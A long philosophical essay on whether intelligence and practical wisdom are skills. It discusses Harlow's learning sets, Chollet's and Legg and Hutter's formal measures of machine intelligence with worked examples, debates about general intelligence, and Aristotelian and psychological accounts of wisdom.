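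Harlow showed a monkey two different objects, one of which always had food under it. The objects changed places from trial to trial, so the monkey had to go by the object, not its position. After a number of trials, he replaced them with a new pair and the monkey had to start again. Eight monkeys worked through 344 such problems, with 50 trials on each of the first 32 and far fewer on most of the rest.

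On the first trial with a new pair, a monkey can only guess. If it finds food under the object it chose, it should choose that object again, and if it doesn't, it should choose the other. At the beginning of the experiment, the monkeys did little better than chance on the second trial and improved slowly over many trials with the same pair. By the end, they chose correctly on the second trial well over nine times in ten, with objects they had seen only once before. Harlow called this acquired ability a "learning set" and described the process as learning to learn.

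Harlow's results are good evidence that an animal can acquire the ability to learn something quickly, but they don't get rid of the regress, because the monkeys acquired their quick way of learning through a slow one. If the slow learning was also a skill, we have to ask how they learned that. If it wasn't a skill, the regress stops there, but we still have to ask whether the slow learning was intelligent. If it was, then some intelligent behaviour is not skilled, as Pavese says. Otherwise, intelligence and skill may have arrived together, which would help someone who identifies the two. Harlow's results are consistent with both possibilities.

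They are also weaker evidence for a general skill of learning than the phrase "learning to learn" suggests. All the problems had the same form, with two objects and one piece of food. The monkeys could use what they had learned on any new pair, but this is only near transfer. To find out whether they had become better at learning in general, one would have to give them a very different task, such as a maze, and compare them with monkeys that had never taken part.

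### Is there a general skill of thinking?

Some philosophers of education doubt that there could be a general skill of thinking. John McPeck argued in *Critical Thinking and Education* (1981) that thinking is always about something, just as teaching is always teaching something. He concluded that it makes no sense to speak of a general skill of thinking, and that schools should teach pupils to think critically within particular subjects.

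McPeck is right that every act of thinking has a subject, but his conclusion doesn't follow. Harvey Siegel, who defended general standards of reasoning in *Educating Reason* (1988), replied that one could argue in the same way against teaching people to cycle. Every cyclist rides a particular bicycle, but she doesn't have to relearn cycling when she buys a new one. McPeck's conclusion also depends on how much thinking about one subject has in common with thinking about another, and we can't infer that from his premise.

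McPeck's better argument is that subjects differ in what counts as a good reason. A mathematician who has checked a claim for the first million numbers has not proved it, but a doctor whose treatment had worked in all of a million cases would have excellent evidence for it. Judging reasons in medicine therefore requires knowing a good deal of medicine, including how doctors find things out. This argument establishes that no course in reasoning could replace knowledge of the subject, but it doesn't follow that there is no general skill of reasoning. Cyclists also need to know the roads, and they still have a general skill of cycling.

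Siegel and Robert Ennis, another philosopher of education, answered that some standards hold in every subject or in a great many. A contradiction is a fault in history as well as in physics. There is reason to be cautious about a witness who stands to gain from being believed, whether he is selling a drug or describing a battle. A pupil who knows that two things can go together without either causing the other can use this in economics, medicine and ordinary life.

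They seem to be right about this, and even Barrow, who rejects the idea of general thinking skills, agrees about contradiction. But a standard can apply across subjects without there being a general skill of applying it. Ryle's stupid chess player knew the right maxims but could not tell when to apply them. A student may likewise know that correlation is not causation, say so in her statistics exam, and that evening change her diet because of a newspaper story about long-lived people who eat olives. The standard applies to the story as much as to the exam question, but she doesn't think of it.

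Pavese's position allows for a single set of standards even if people acquire a separate skill in applying them for each subject they study. Or a student who has met the same mistake in five subjects might begin to notice it in a sixth. Ennis saw that analysing the idea of thinking could not settle which of these happens. In *Critical Thinking and Subject Specificity* (1989), he distinguished the claim that general thinking is impossible in principle from the claim that people seldom carry what they learn in one subject over to another. McPeck's argument from the nature of thinking concerns only what is possible in principle, but a school deciding whether to teach a separate course in reasoning also needs to know how often its pupils would use what they learned outside the course.

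## Intelligence as ease of learning new skills

Hand partly agrees with McPeck. He thinks that theorizing is something people do within many different activities, not an activity in its own right, so nobody can be competent at theorizing as such. But someone may still find it easy to learn nearly all the activities that involve a lot of it. Hand defines intelligence as this general aptitude for activities that depend heavily on theorizing.

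He counts plans, excuses and anecdotes as theories, along with hypotheses and proofs. Academic subjects and games of strategy depend heavily on theories of these kinds. Some sports and routine factory jobs hardly do, so an intelligent person has little or no advantage in learning them.

Hand admits that some people might be gifted at mathematics and others at medicine, without anyone being gifted at theory-heavy activities in general. His evidence for a general aptitude is everyday experience of schools, where certain pupils learn all the theoretical subjects easily and other children call them "the brains". He accepts that some people don't fit on the scale at all, such as someone with a talent for history and none for mathematics.

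This evidence is rather weak. A child who seems quick at everything may have parents who help her with everything, or she may read well, which makes most school subjects easier.

### Can a test measure ease of learning?

Hand argues that a one-off test cannot measure intelligence, because it shows the level someone has reached and not how hard it was to get there. But the level can also tell us a good deal about the learning if we know where everyone started. If people began at the same level and at the same time, those who have reached the highest level have learned fastest. A vocabulary test for children of the same age at the same school partly meets these conditions, but some of the children had a head start.

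A test can also include the learning it measures. Suppose an examiner invents a language with thirty words and a few rules of grammar, teaches it to a group of people, and counts how many short lessons each person needs before translating ten sentences correctly. The test takes one afternoon, and it measures how easily they learned. Harlow's experiment did much the same for monkeys. Hand says that we can assess an aptitude only by monitoring someone's learning over a period of time, but his argument doesn't establish how long that period must be. So his conclusion holds only for one-off tests that involve no learning.

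Aptitude is still hard to measure in practice. The afternoon test measures how quickly people pick up a small invented language, which may be a poor predictor of how they would cope with a law degree. Someone who already speaks four languages will probably do well on it whether or not she learns other things quickly. A teacher who has known a pupil for three years has seen far more learning, but she also has trouble telling aptitude from a head start. To measure aptitude, we need to know what the learner knew at the beginning and how much she has practised since.

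### A formula for learning efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet tried to include both of these in a formula in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He worried that developers could make a system skilled at almost any task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the tasks require it to generalize. He offers this as a useful definition for AI research, not as the only correct one.

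Chollet distinguishes between the system that learns and the program it produces. If a learning algorithm trains on a game and produces a program that plays it, the program has the skill, and any intelligence belongs to the algorithm. Ryle would have disliked this, because he thought that intelligence shows in the playing. The distinction is also harder to make for people, since the same person learns chess and plays it.

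For a system that has to reach a set level at each task, the formula, with its subscripts simplified, is:

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $T$ | A task in the chosen range (the "scope"), such as one game |
| $\theta_T$ | The level of skill that counts as having learned the task |
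| $\omega_T$ | How much we value reaching that level |
| $C$ | A course of training that gets the system to that level |
| $p_C$ | The probability that training takes that course |
| $GD$ | Generalization difficulty: how much the task demands beyond what worked in training |
| $P$ | Prior knowledge of the task |
| $E$ | Experience of the task |

The sum includes only courses of training that succeed, so a system that often fails to reach the level gets a lower score.

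Chollet measures the last three quantities by the lengths of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that plays a game well enough is 1,000 bits long. If the system's starting state supplies 100 of those bits, its prior knowledge is 0.1. Its experience is the new and relevant information that training offers it, again as a share of the 1,000 bits. The generalization difficulty is the share still missing when the starting state is combined with the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training. If 500 bits are missing, the difficulty is 0.5.

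One of his examples shows why the simplest program that worked in training may not be good enough. A system learns that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and the point 0.15 is "true". The very short rule that points above zero are true fits both. But the next point, −0.1, is also true, so the rule gets it wrong. A longer program that stored both points and copied the answer from the nearer one would have got it right.

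If the simplest rule that worked in training also works afterwards, the generalization difficulty is zero. The task then adds nothing to the system's score, however well the system performs.

### Twenty games and a million games

Suppose two systems, Quick and Slow, reach the same level at this game, Quick after 20 games and Slow after 1,000,000. A test of how well they now play would not distinguish them.

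To apply the formula, suppose both systems always reach the required level, reaching it has a value of 1 ($\omega_T \theta_T = 1$), and both have prior knowledge of 0.1 and generalization difficulty of 0.5. Each game offers Quick 20 bits of new, relevant information, for a total of 400 bits, or an experience of 0.4. Slow takes in so little from each game that the same information is still new many games later and counts again. Over a million games, this comes to 9,900 bits, or an experience of 9.9.

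$$I_{\text{Quick}} = \frac{0.5}{0.1 + 0.4} = 1 \qquad\qquad I_{\text{Slow}} = \frac{0.5}{0.1 + 9.9} = 0.05$$

Quick is only twenty times as intelligent as Slow at this task, even though Slow played 50,000 times as many games, because Chollet counts information rather than games. Extra games would not count against a system that had already learned everything it needed from its first 20. In practice, a million games might also cover more of the situations that come up later, which would lower the generalization difficulty for Slow and reduce its score further.

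Learning from 20 games isn't always impressive. Suppose Quick's developers had written most of a winning strategy into it, so that its prior knowledge was 0.9 and its experience only 0.05. The generalization difficulty would then be at most 0.1, because only a tenth of the solution was missing at the start, and Quick's score would be at most about 0.1 instead of 1.

Nobody can calculate these scores for real systems, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. In practice, Chollet advises comparing systems that start with similar knowledge, choosing a level of skill that all of them can reach, and measuring how much experience each needs to reach it.

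His own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), instead fixes the amount of experience and counts successes. Each task shows about three examples of one grid of coloured squares turning into another, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A person can take the test in one sitting but has to learn something in every task. Hand's objection therefore doesn't apply, provided that test-takers haven't practised on similar puzzles.

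The formula also helps answer whether training can make someone more intelligent. When Tom practises pattern puzzles every evening, he needs less experience to master the next batch, but only because he now has more prior knowledge of such puzzles. His score under the formula may not change. If he instead learned a better way of learning that contained hardly any information about particular puzzles, he would need less experience without having much more prior knowledge, so his score would go up. Chollet likewise treats people's inborn learning strategies as part of their intelligence, and their inborn knowledge as something a fair test should allow for. He admits that the boundary between the two is partly a matter of judgement, since knowledge helps people learn.

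Efficient learning may not be all there is to intelligence. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that efficient learning is one way intelligence shows, but doubts that the definition captures the whole ordinary notion. An elderly judge, for example, may be slow to learn a new filing system or a new language and still see at once what matters in a complicated case. Chollet could say that her skill is the product of intelligence she had when she was younger, but most people would still call her intelligent because of how she handles cases now.

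### Counting results instead

Legg and Hutter, two AI researchers, proposed a different measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They think of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be a game, a maze or anything else that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. Their formula is:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

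Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. $E$ now stands for the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward is never more than 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so the simplest environments count most.

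Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, the right answer to an intelligence test question about which number follows 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula also fits these four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their idea of relating intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

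On this measure the chess computer Deep Blue has very little intelligence, because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions have brought reward in which circumstances would score higher, since it could get some reward almost anywhere. Fast learners also have an advantage, because they collect more reward while slow ones are still learning. But it makes no difference to Legg and Hutter whether an agent succeeds by learning or by looking up answers in a gigantic table, whereas Chollet would give almost no credit for the table.

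So the two measures can rank Quick and Slow differently. Suppose that Quick gets a total reward of 0.9 in the new game, and that Slow gets only 0.3 because it plays badly for so long. Now add a simpler game, for which Slow's developers have stored a good strategy. Slow gets 0.9 in this game, and Quick, which has to learn it, gets 0.7. If the shortest description of the simpler game is two bits shorter, that game has four times the weight. Taking the weight of the new game as 1, the totals are:

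$$\text{Quick: } 0.9 + 4 \times 0.7 = 3.7 \qquad\qquad \text{Slow: } 0.3 + 4 \times 0.9 = 3.9$$

If the two systems do equally well everywhere else, Slow is more intelligent by Legg and Hutter's measure. Quick is still far ahead by Chollet's measure, because Slow gets almost no credit for a game that its developers solved in advance.

The result also depends on the programming language used to describe the environments. In another language, the new game might have the shorter description and four times the weight. The totals would then be 4.3 for Quick and 2.1 for Slow. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this problem and have no complete solution, but they expect it to matter little for highly intelligent machines, so long as the language is simple. Their measure also can't be computed exactly, which makes it hard to build a practical test from it, as Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation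 of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

Chollet's view is closer to what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, since a pupil who has memorized the answers at the back of the book doesn't seem intelligent for doing so. Someone who only wants a job done may still prefer to count results, because a stored solution works as well for her as a new one, but stored solutions help only with problems that somebody foresaw.

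In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) suggest that AI researchers measure how broadly and reliably a system performs instead of trying to measure intelligence. They start with its average performance over a range of tasks, but also consider how its success changes with difficulty, because two systems can have the same average even if one fails only at the hardest tasks and the other only at easy ones. This approach doesn't require a hidden quality called intelligence, and it is close to the activity view.

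A system's performance on tested tasks is good evidence of how well it will do similar ones. Dhar and colleagues use learning theory to argue that doing well at many tasks is evidence about new ones, but their argument applies only to related tasks. Someone who wants to use a system for a very different task has to know whether it can learn that task.

### Is any learner general?

Both formulas assume that some learners are better than others across a wide range of tasks. Wolpert and Macready's 1997 no-free-lunch theorem concerns methods that search for a good solution by trying one candidate after another. It shows that any two such methods that never try the same candidate twice do equally well on average over every possible problem, if all problems count equally. This may seem to rule out the differences between learners that the formulas assume.

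Something similar is true of prediction. Suppose a system sees three digits, each 0 or 1, and has to guess a fourth. There are sixteen possible sequences of four digits. Whatever the first three are, the fourth is 0 in one sequence and 1 in another. So every rule for guessing is right in exactly eight of the sixteen sequences, whether the rule is "guess the most common digit so far" or "guess the least common".

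The theorem implies that nobody can learn from experience without making assumptions about the world. Chollet concludes that the assumptions people are born with make learning possible rather than hold it back.

The theorem is compatible with some learners doing better than others in the actual world, where some problems are much more common than others. If the four digits record whether it rained on four successive days, and wet days tend to come together, then a system that predicts more of the same will do better than one that predicts a change. Legg and Hutter defend their own measure on the similar ground that it gives some environments more weight than others. The theorem doesn't favour specialists either, since a specialist's average over every possible problem is no better than any other learner's.

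Chollet accepts the objection that human intelligence covers only a narrow range of tasks. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, for example, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule, which is always to go to the farthest point. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can swim a lake or climb a mountain but would not survive on the surface of Venus. On this account, general intelligence comes in degrees, and we have to say which range of tasks we have in mind.

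Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, goes further. He said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialized and only seems general to us. For example, he said people are worse at chess than computers because they can't keep enough possible moves in memory.

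Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialize to some extent. But he said a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models come close to this. He found it amazing that humans, who evolved as hunter-gatherers, had invented chess at all.

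Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, answer Hassabis in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They deny that people have either kind of intelligence. Even if a brain could in principle compute anything, they argue, its limited memory, time and attention let it deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet. A machine that tried every possible program would eventually find one that fit whatever examples it was given, but the search might take longer than the age of the universe. Hardly anyone would call that machine intelligent. As Chollet says, intelligence depends on how efficiently a system learns.

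LeCun's argument shows only that people are not the best possible chess players and that there are many things they can't learn. Athletes are generally fit even though a cheetah can outrun all of them. A capacity can help with very different tasks even if it is useless for most logically possible tasks. Hassabis's point about inventing chess and building aeroplanes is good evidence that people have some such capacities, although inventions like these also depend on many people building on one another's work.

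### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues suggest that AI researchers aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead of general intelligence. A system has it if it can adapt to do better than people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They don't say what makes a task useful. They consider their definition similar to Chollet's, but object to calling such a system general and to using human performance as the benchmark.

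Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialists do better because resources are limited. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero. But a system that can adapt doesn't have to prepare for every task in advance, because it can learn tasks as they come up. Learning one task can also help with another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that this happens when tasks have a common structure, though they point out that training on several tasks at once can make a system worse at some of them.

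They sum up their position by saying that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry. This may be good advice about finished systems. But if we separate the learner from the programs it produces, as Chollet does, one learner could produce both a program that folds proteins and another that folds laundry. That learner would be general in the ordinary sense even if each program could do only one thing. A system that could adapt to any task people can do would have much of what people want from general intelligence, whatever we call it.

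LeCun's own view treats intelligence as an aptitude. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that he later suggested current language models are not intelligent, because intelligence shows in solving new problems without any prior training, not in knowledge or learned skills. Taken literally, this standard is too strict. Every adult brings years of learning to a new problem, and no-free-lunch reasoning shows that a learner with no assumptions would do no better than chance.

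Goldfeder and colleagues propose measuring adaptability by how fast a system learns new tasks. This could reverse the ranking of Quick and Slow again. If each of Quick's 20 games takes an hour, Quick needs 20 hours to learn. If Slow plays 100 games a second in a simulation, it finishes its million games in under three hours, so it learns in less time than Quick.

This comparison may be the right one for a board game, since games are easy to simulate, but it would be a poor way to compare trainee surgeons, who cannot practise on a million patients. Chollet accepts that efficiency could also be measured in time, computing power, energy or risk, but he thinks efficiency in using information is the most relevant to AI research at present. Goldfeder and colleagues mostly discuss time, and sometimes efficiency under realistic resource limits, but they don't say how to weigh one resource against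 another.

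## Whether practical wisdom is a skill

Someone who learns quickly may still live badly. She might master tax law, Portuguese and the cello, then lend her savings to a swindler and fall out with every friend who warned her. She lacks practical wisdom, and philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether people can acquire it by practice, as she learned the cello.

The dispute began with virtue, meaning good character traits such as courage and kindness. Almost all ancient Greek philosophers compared virtue with skills like shoemaking and medicine, and some thought it was itself a skill. Dougherty (2020) explains in *The Importance of Roles in the Skill Analogy* that Aristotle found the comparison a helpful starting point but denied that virtue is a skill. Aristotle also believed that practical wisdom and the virtues require each other, so most of his reasons for denying that virtue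 is a skill also apply to practical wisdom.

### Aristotle's reasons

Aristotle discusses skill and practical wisdom together in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. One of his arguments starts from the difference between making something and acting:

1. The purpose of making something is the product, as the purpose of shoemaking is shoes.
2. The purpose of acting well is simply to act well.
3. Craft skill is for making things, and practical wisdom is for acting.
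4. So practical wisdom is not a craft skill.

A man who returns a lost wallet because it is the honest thing to do isn't trying to produce anything. In Book II, Aristotle adds that we can judge a craftsman's product without knowing why he made it. But returning the wallet is fully honest only if the man chose to do it for its own sake and from a settled character.

This argument proves little about skill in the modern sense, since tennis players and dancers are skilled but make nothing. Even medicine, the craft Aristotle mentions most often, doesn't fit the argument well. Birondo, in *Aristotle and Expertise*, quotes Aristotle's remark elsewhere that a doctor can give excellent treatment to a patient who will never be healthy, so we can't judge her work by its product alone. Birondo suspects that Aristotle was relying on the attitudes of his well-born listeners, who lived in a slave economy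 and had little interest in a craftsman's reasons for working.

Another argument concerns deliberate mistakes:

1. Someone who makes a mistake on purpose may be just as skilled as if he had made none.
2. Someone who acts badly on purpose shows that he lacks practical wisdom.
3. So practical wisdom is not a skill.

A pianist who plays a wrong note on purpose to make her pupil laugh is a better pianist than one who couldn't help it, but a man who humiliates his brother at a wedding on purpose is no wiser than one who does it by misjudging a joke. Pavese's condition that people can choose not to use a skill, or can make mistakes on purpose, supports the claim about the pianist.

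The second premise is open to doubt. We often say that someone who acted badly "knew better", and some people give their friends excellent advice about money and marriage that they don't follow themselves. If practical wisdom is only good judgement about what to do, these people have a good deal of it and can leave it unused, as they could any skill. Aristotle would deny that they are wise, because he thinks a wise person also acts on her judgement. So his argument succeeds only if wisdom includes the motivation to act well.

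Aristotle also distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to find and carry out the means to any goal. Cleverness is admirable when the goal is noble and villainous when it is bad. Practical wisdom serves only good goals, so it can't be the same as cleverness. To conclude that it isn't a skill, we have to add that every skill can serve bad goals. That seems true, since even a doctor could use her knowledge of medicine to poison someone.

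But much of practical wisdom does seem to be an ability that could serve any goal. Stichter's *The Role of Motivation and Wisdom in Virtues as Skills* describes two people who see a child drowning in a fast river. One jumps in at once and can't keep up with the current. The other runs along the bank until she is well ahead of the child, then jumps in. Both want equally to save the child, but only the second knows how. A generous person and a successful swindler both notice what other people need, though their goals differ.

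Perhaps wisdom is only cleverness used for good ends. A lifeguard and a smuggler may have the same ability to swim but use it for different purposes.

### Modern versions of the skill view

The philosopher Julia Annas, in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), holds that virtue is like skills that people can keep improving. Learners of such skills need what she calls a drive to aspire, which means they want to understand why experts do things as they do, to work things out for themselves, and to keep getting better. Building houses and playing the piano require this drive, but tying shoelaces doesn't. Dougherty objects that the best builder might lose all interest in improving and still be the best. He seems to be right. The desire to improve helps people acquire and maintain a skill, but it isn't part of the skill.

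In *Practical Skills and Practical Wisdom in Virtue*, Stichter (2015) goes further than Annas and argues that the virtues are moral skills. He answers the argument from deliberate mistakes by distinguishing the performance from the performer. A doctor may carry out an unnecessary procedure very skilfully, but she is a bad doctor if she recommended it for the money. We judge skilled people by their motives too, as we do kind people.

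Birondo thinks that motives can count against expertise itself. If a surgeon makes only half-hearted attempts at routine life-saving operations, it is no defence that she could do them if she really wanted to. He compares her to a man who says he could be faithful to his wife if he really wanted to. His example of a basketball player, apparently a true story, is less convincing. The player was averaging 8.6 rebounds a game when he learned, before the last game of the season, that 18 more would earn him $50,000. He had all 18 by half-time. Birondo counts the motive against the player's expertise, but one could equally say that he had been that skilled all along.

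Dougherty thinks we should instead compare the virtuous person with a good doctor or cobbler, who fills a role well, and not with someone who is merely good at treating illnesses or making shoes. This fits the examples better, but filling a role well seems to take commitment as well as skill, and commitment to a role is not always admirable. Birondo accepts that a drug cartel's hitman can be a genuine expert, and the world would be better off if such a hitman were less committed to his role.

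Although Stichter thinks that the virtues are skills, he denies that practical wisdom is one. He argues that the goal of any skill is essentially fixed, and that an expert can pursue it without asking whether it is worth pursuing. A tennis player who stops to help at a road accident on her way to a match shows good judgement about what matters, but stopping doesn't make her a better tennis player. Similarly, someone can become an expert at deceptive advertising, though a wise person would give it up.

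Jason Swartwood defends the opposite view in *Wisdom as an Expert Skill* (2013). He argues that wisdom is primarily the same kind of achievement as expert decision-making in fields such as firefighting. Experienced fire commanders often recognise a situation as similar to earlier ones and know what to do without deliberating, but they have to think when something is unfamiliar. Tsai's *Wisdom* lists the five abilities that make up this expertise in Swartwood's account: intuition, deliberation, awareness of one's own thinking, self-control and self-improvement. Swartwood holds that experts reason about ends as well as means. A fire commander has to protect her crew, the residents and their property, and sometimes she must decide which matters most.

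Stichter replies that firefighting has several fixed goals, and that a commander can balance them without asking whether they are worthwhile. But Birondo points out that on Aristotle's account practical wisdom also has a fixed goal, which is to live well. The wise person has to work out what living well means in her circumstances, and doctors face similar questions about health. If an incurable patient who is suffering asks to come off life support, her doctor must decide whether pursuing health in this case means agreeing. This is a good reply to Stichter, because a fixed goal doesn't distinguish skill from wisdom if experts have to interpret the goal.

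In *Practical Wisdom, Extended Rationality, and Human Agency*, Hacker-Wright (2023) argues that reasoning well about ends takes a different ability from reasoning about means. If two people see a five-dollar bill floating in water full of sharks, neither may swim out to get it, but one may just happen to prefer safety to five dollars while the other has grasped that her life is worth more. Hacker-Wright thinks only the second draws on practical wisdom, which requires some general idea of a good human life. He doesn't think this takes philosophical training. He recalls how the young Augustine, preparing to praise the emperor in a speech full of lies, saw a drunken beggar in the street. Augustine realised that the beggar was happier than he was, and had earned his wine more honestly than Augustine was earning his reputation.

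Hacker-Wright's example shows that wisdom is more than skill at finding means. Judging ends could still be a skill too, because people can do it well or badly and may learn to do it better, as magistrates do.

Tsai regards wisdom as a kind of skill. He argues that people are wise if and only if they know how to live well, and that they know how to live well if and only if they have skill or expertise in living well. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which anyone who doubts that there is such a skill will reject. Tsai adds that a wise person must reliably succeed in living well, which may be too strict. A wise woman whose country is at war might lose her home, her health and her children through no fault of her own. Tsai allows for some bad luck, since a skill makes success reliable rather than certain, but this woman's bad luck might last for the rest of her life.

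### What a learner would practise

Aristotle says that a wise person deliberates well about the good life in general, not just about one part of it, such as health or strength. This makes it hard to see what a learner would practise. According to the research on expertise that Stichter summarises, becoming an expert in any field takes about 10 years or 10,000 hours. A learner has to pick out a specific weakness, work on it, and find out whether she is improving, because repeating what she can already do is not enough. "Live better" is not a specific goal, and Stichter, like the philosopher Daniel Jacobson before him, doubts that anyone could get accurate feedback on it.

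Ruth, a hypothetical surgeon, shows excellent judgement at the hospital. She notices when a patient is too frightened to ask questions, she knows when not to operate, and younger surgeons come to her for advice. At home, she interrupts her husband to solve problems he only wanted to talk about, and she has missed most of her son's birthdays.

Ruth had plenty of feedback when she was learning surgery. If she tied a blood vessel badly, it bled, and an experienced surgeon stood next to her. She has now done the same operation hundreds of times. But she has only one son, and he will be ten only once. When he stopped asking whether she would be home for dinner, she thought he was becoming more independent. She may not discover that she was wrong until he is thirty, when she can no longer try again.

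She could still practise parts of family life. For a month, she might try to let her husband finish speaking, and ask him every Sunday how she had done. Patience and attentiveness have fairly specific goals, which helps explain how Stichter can regard individual virtues as skills without regarding wisdom as one.

But surgical skill and patience aren't enough for Ruth to decide whether to take an extra shift on her son's birthday. She also has to weigh the shift against the birthday. Stichter adopts the philosopher Susan Wolf's view that such comparisons require a single body of knowledge about what is valuable in life. Knowing the value of money, for example, includes knowing when to spend it and when to give it away, so nobody can fully understand its value without understanding the value of other things.

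Suppose that Ruth takes the shift, saves a patient whom another surgeon might have lost, and comes home to find her son in tears. She knows what happened, but she can't judge from that alone whether she decided well. She also needs a sense of how much each outcome matters, and that sense is what she is trying to improve.

This is a serious difficulty for the skill view, but perhaps not a fatal one. Literary critics also lack an independent measure of success, yet they learn from teachers, arguments and rereading books they were wrong about. Swartwood, in *Practice for Wisdom*, stresses critical reflection on cases. Ruth could ask herself whether she would excuse a colleague who missed his daughter's birthday for a conference and, if not, what makes her case different. This might reveal that her judgements are inconsistent, though making them consistent wouldn't guarantee that they were right.

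Other people's reactions can also mislead a learner. Stichter quotes the philosopher Nancy Snow on how false beliefs about women and enslaved African Americans led to mistakes about what flourishing meant for them and which of their traits were virtues. These mistakes often benefited the people who made them. A wife whose neighbours all praised her obedience got regular, consistent feedback that didn't make her wiser.

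*The Skill Model* (2023) argues that ordinary skills are an informative model of good practical reasoning only if we assess them by standards that don't depend on the agent. A tennis player can't win a match by deciding that she has won it. If wisdom is a skill in the same sense, there must be an independent standard of living well, and calling wisdom a skill doesn't establish what that standard is.

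### Experiments on wise reasoning

Ruth might give a younger colleague excellent advice about a problem she handles badly herself. The psychologists Igor Grossmann and Ethan Kross found a similar pattern in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (2014). The title refers to the biblical king, who judged other people's disputes wisely but managed his own life poorly. They asked people in long-term relationships to imagine that either their own partner or a friend's partner had been unfaithful. People reasoned more wisely about the friend's problem. They were more willing to admit the limits of what they knew, consider other points of view and look for a compromise. The difference disappeared when the researchers asked them to think about their own problem as an outsider would.

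Wise reasoning also varies from day to day. In *Wise Reasoning in the Face of Everyday Life Challenges* (2016), Grossmann, Gerlach and Denissen asked about 150 adults in Berlin to keep a diary for a little over a week, reporting a difficult event each day and how they had thought about it. The same person often reasoned much more wisely on one day than on another, and people reasoned more wisely about social situations than about ones they faced alone.

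Some people can be consistently wiser than others even if each person's wisdom varies from moment to moment, just as Cairo is warmer than Oslo even though its temperature varies a good deal over the year. These results therefore don't rule out lasting differences in wisdom, but they do show that a single conversation or decision is poor evidence of how wise someone is.

Grossmann and colleagues then tried to train wise reasoning in two experiments with a total of 555 adults, reported in *Training for Wisdom* (2021). In the first, Canadians wrote every day for a month about the day's most significant experience. Some wrote in the first person ("I was angry with my sister") and others in the third person ("Ruth was angry with her sister"). Those who wrote in the third person reasoned more wisely about difficult events involving other people at the end of the month than at the beginning. The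 second experiment lasted a week and added a group who received no instructions about pronouns. Writing in the third person again led to wiser reasoning than writing in the first person or without instructions about pronouns.

This is good evidence that practice can change how people reason about conflicts, at least for a while. But the exercise closely resembles the test, since in both people reflect on events in their own lives. The measure also leaves out whether people's goals were good. Aristotle would call a swindler clever rather than wise, even if he was modest about how much he knew, considered several possible outcomes, and looked carefully at the matter from his victim's point of view.

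An older research programme in Berlin has the same limitation. Paul Baltes and Ursula Staudinger, whom Tsai cites as psychologists who view wisdom as a skill, defined it as expertise in "the fundamental pragmatics of life". Participants thought aloud about problems such as a fifteen-year-old girl who wants to get married right away, and judges scored their answers on five criteria: factual knowledge about life, knowledge of how to deal with it, attention to people's stage of life, recognition that values differ, and ability to handle uncertainty. None of these criteria requires the speaker to have good values.

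In *A Multifunction Approach to Assessing Aristotelian Phronesis* (2022), Darnell, Fowers and Kristjánsson tried to measure practical wisdom as Aristotle understood it. They divided it into four functions: noticing what matters morally in a situation, weighing considerations that conflict, having a general idea of a good life, and keeping one's emotions in line with one's judgement. They measured these functions with existing tests and questionnaires, and the scores fitted a model with a single underlying quality. People who had more of this quality also reported more helpful behaviour.

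This quality may not be wisdom. People who read carefully or want to make a good impression might do better on all four parts and also describe themselves as helpful. Swartwood has argued that nobody can measure practical wisdom and that psychologists should stop trying. Ruth's case suggests one reason. To score her decision about the shift, psychologists would have to know what the right decision was, and they have no special knowledge of that.

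In 2021, the psychologist Daniel Lapsley raised a different doubt. If ordinary psychological concepts can account for everything we attribute to practical wisdom, the idea is superfluous, and if they can't, it is unclear what the idea explains. He compares it to the ether, the invisible substance that physicists once thought light needed to travel. Defenders of practical wisdom answer that the comparison doesn't fit, because physicists found that the ether didn't exist, whereas chemists who found that water is H₂O showed what water consists of. Similarly, if wisdom turned out to consist of several familiar abilities, some people would still be wiser than others. But it would be harder to maintain that wisdom is a single skill.

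### Completing a task and engaging in an activity

In *Where lies the grail?*, Hasselberger and Lott (2023) use the idea of practical wisdom to criticise common ways of thinking about human-level AI. They distinguish two ways of doing something intelligently. The first is completing a task efficiently, which means bringing about the result that counts as success, such as checkmate in chess. The second is engaging intelligently in an activity, which means judging well when, where, how and why to do it, given everything else one might be doing.

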